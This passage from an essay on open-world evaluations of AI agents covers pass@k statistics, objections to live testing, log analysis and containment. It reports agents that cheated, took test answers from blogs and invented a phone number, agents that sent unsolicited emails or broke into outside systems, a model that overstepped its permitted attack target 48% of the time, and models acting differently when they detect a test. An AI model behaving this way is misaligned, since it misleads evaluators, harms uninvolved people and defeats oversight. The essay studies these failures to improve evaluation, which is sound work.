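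The formula for pass@k also assumes that each try is independent. If an agent always succeeds with one kind of app in ten and never with the others, its average success rate is 10%, but trying ten times with the same app doesn't help. To measure pass@10 for a particular task, an evaluator has to repeat that task.

### Four objections

Open-world evaluations are hard to repeat. Apple may change its forms or assign a stricter reviewer, so a second team could get a different result even if neither team made a mistake. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but argue that standardising a task is part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work, and that publishing the logs still lets other researchers check the analysis. Those researchers could catch a misreading of what happened, but they couldn't tell from the logs whether it would happen again.

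Human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the essay version of the paper, describes an attempt to have coding agents train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and cheated when working alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record when, why and how anyone steps in, so that readers can judge for themselves. Such a record works well for a restart after a crash but less well for advice, because even a brief hint can contain the idea the agent was missing.

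An agent with access to the web may also find an answer instead of working it out. This hardly matters for the App Store task, since human developers look things up too. It would matter a lot for research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished questions. Because the web keeps growing, an agent that does better next year may just have found a better guide. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't claim to have solved it.

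The last objection is that these tests can't rank models. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, and each gets one run. Both will succeed or both will fail 48% of the time, and only the worse agent will succeed 16% of the time, so the test would rank them correctly just 36% of the time. *Beyond Final Scores* also found that the same agent's results varied substantially from run to run. Kapoor and colleagues agree that someone who wants to compare agents should use a benchmark. Medical exams that use only a few realistic cases have the same problem separating candidates of similar ability.

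### Reading the full record of a run

The calculations above treat each run as a single success or failure, but a run that lasts several days provides much more evidence. The logs record what the agent did at each step, and usually some of its reasoning. An evaluator can use them to see whether the agent nearly failed a run it passed, or whether a failure was related to the capability she was testing.

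*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which reading agents' logs changed the interpretation of a score. Some agents had found the answers to a cybersecurity test on blogs. In other tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures. The researchers also found that a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers' requests understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed five times out of five, because its tasks contained mistakes and ambiguities.

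Reading the logs can also uncover harm that the final score doesn't reflect. Two agents may both fail to fix a program, one because of a typing error and the other because it deleted part of the project. They would get the same outcome score, even though the second did more harm. In a milder example, the run with the invented phone number counted as a success.

Reading the logs takes a long time. The team behind the research experiment spent over a hundred hours analysing them, according to its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. *Transect* (2026) describes software for reading such logs and a trial of it on one run from the CRUX research experiments. The agents in that run generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read them all. Subagents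 produced 89% of the tokens, so someone who read only the main agent's output would miss most of the work.

AI models can search the logs faster than people, but they may overlook things too. Human readers may notice the failures they expected and miss others, as Kirgis and colleagues admit could have happened in their experiment. The co-authors read the same evidence and still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just become stuck on their first interpretation. Publishing the logs partly helps, because someone with different expectations can look for what the team missed. At first, the team could publish the logs for only one of the two research questions, because the paper on the other wasn't yet public.

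### Realism and containment

Mistakes in a live test can affect people who never agreed to take part, while those in an isolated test usually affect only the evaluator. In another open-world experiment, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

As precautions, Kapoor and colleagues ran the agent on a virtual machine, checked on it once a day, and required a person to approve the app's release. But the agent submitted the app after 45 minutes, so a daily check could easily come too late to stop the invented phone number from reaching Apple. They now recommend having a second AI system watch the agent as it works.

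An evaluator could prevent such harm by building an imitation App Store, but every precaution like this removes part of the task. An imitation has no real reviewer with unpredictable objections, and a model may notice that the store is fake. If a person has to approve every message before the agent sends it, the test is safer, but the agent also gets a second chance to catch its mistakes. Patients with frontal lobe damage got similar help when an examiner told them what to do next.

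The conflict is worst for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators shouldn't let a model attack a real hospital's computers to find out whether it can break in, so they have to use copies and accept some loss of realism. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, prompted by one of the 2026 incidents, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so the result doesn't guarantee that GPT-6 Astra will stay within its permitted target outside the test.

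Evaluators can use harmless tasks to estimate how much containment changes the results. They could give an agent the same form to submit on a real website and on a copy, repeat this many times, and compare how often it succeeds, asks for help or makes something up. If the results are similar, evaluators have more reason to trust the copy for tasks too dangerous to run live, although an agent might still treat those tasks differently.
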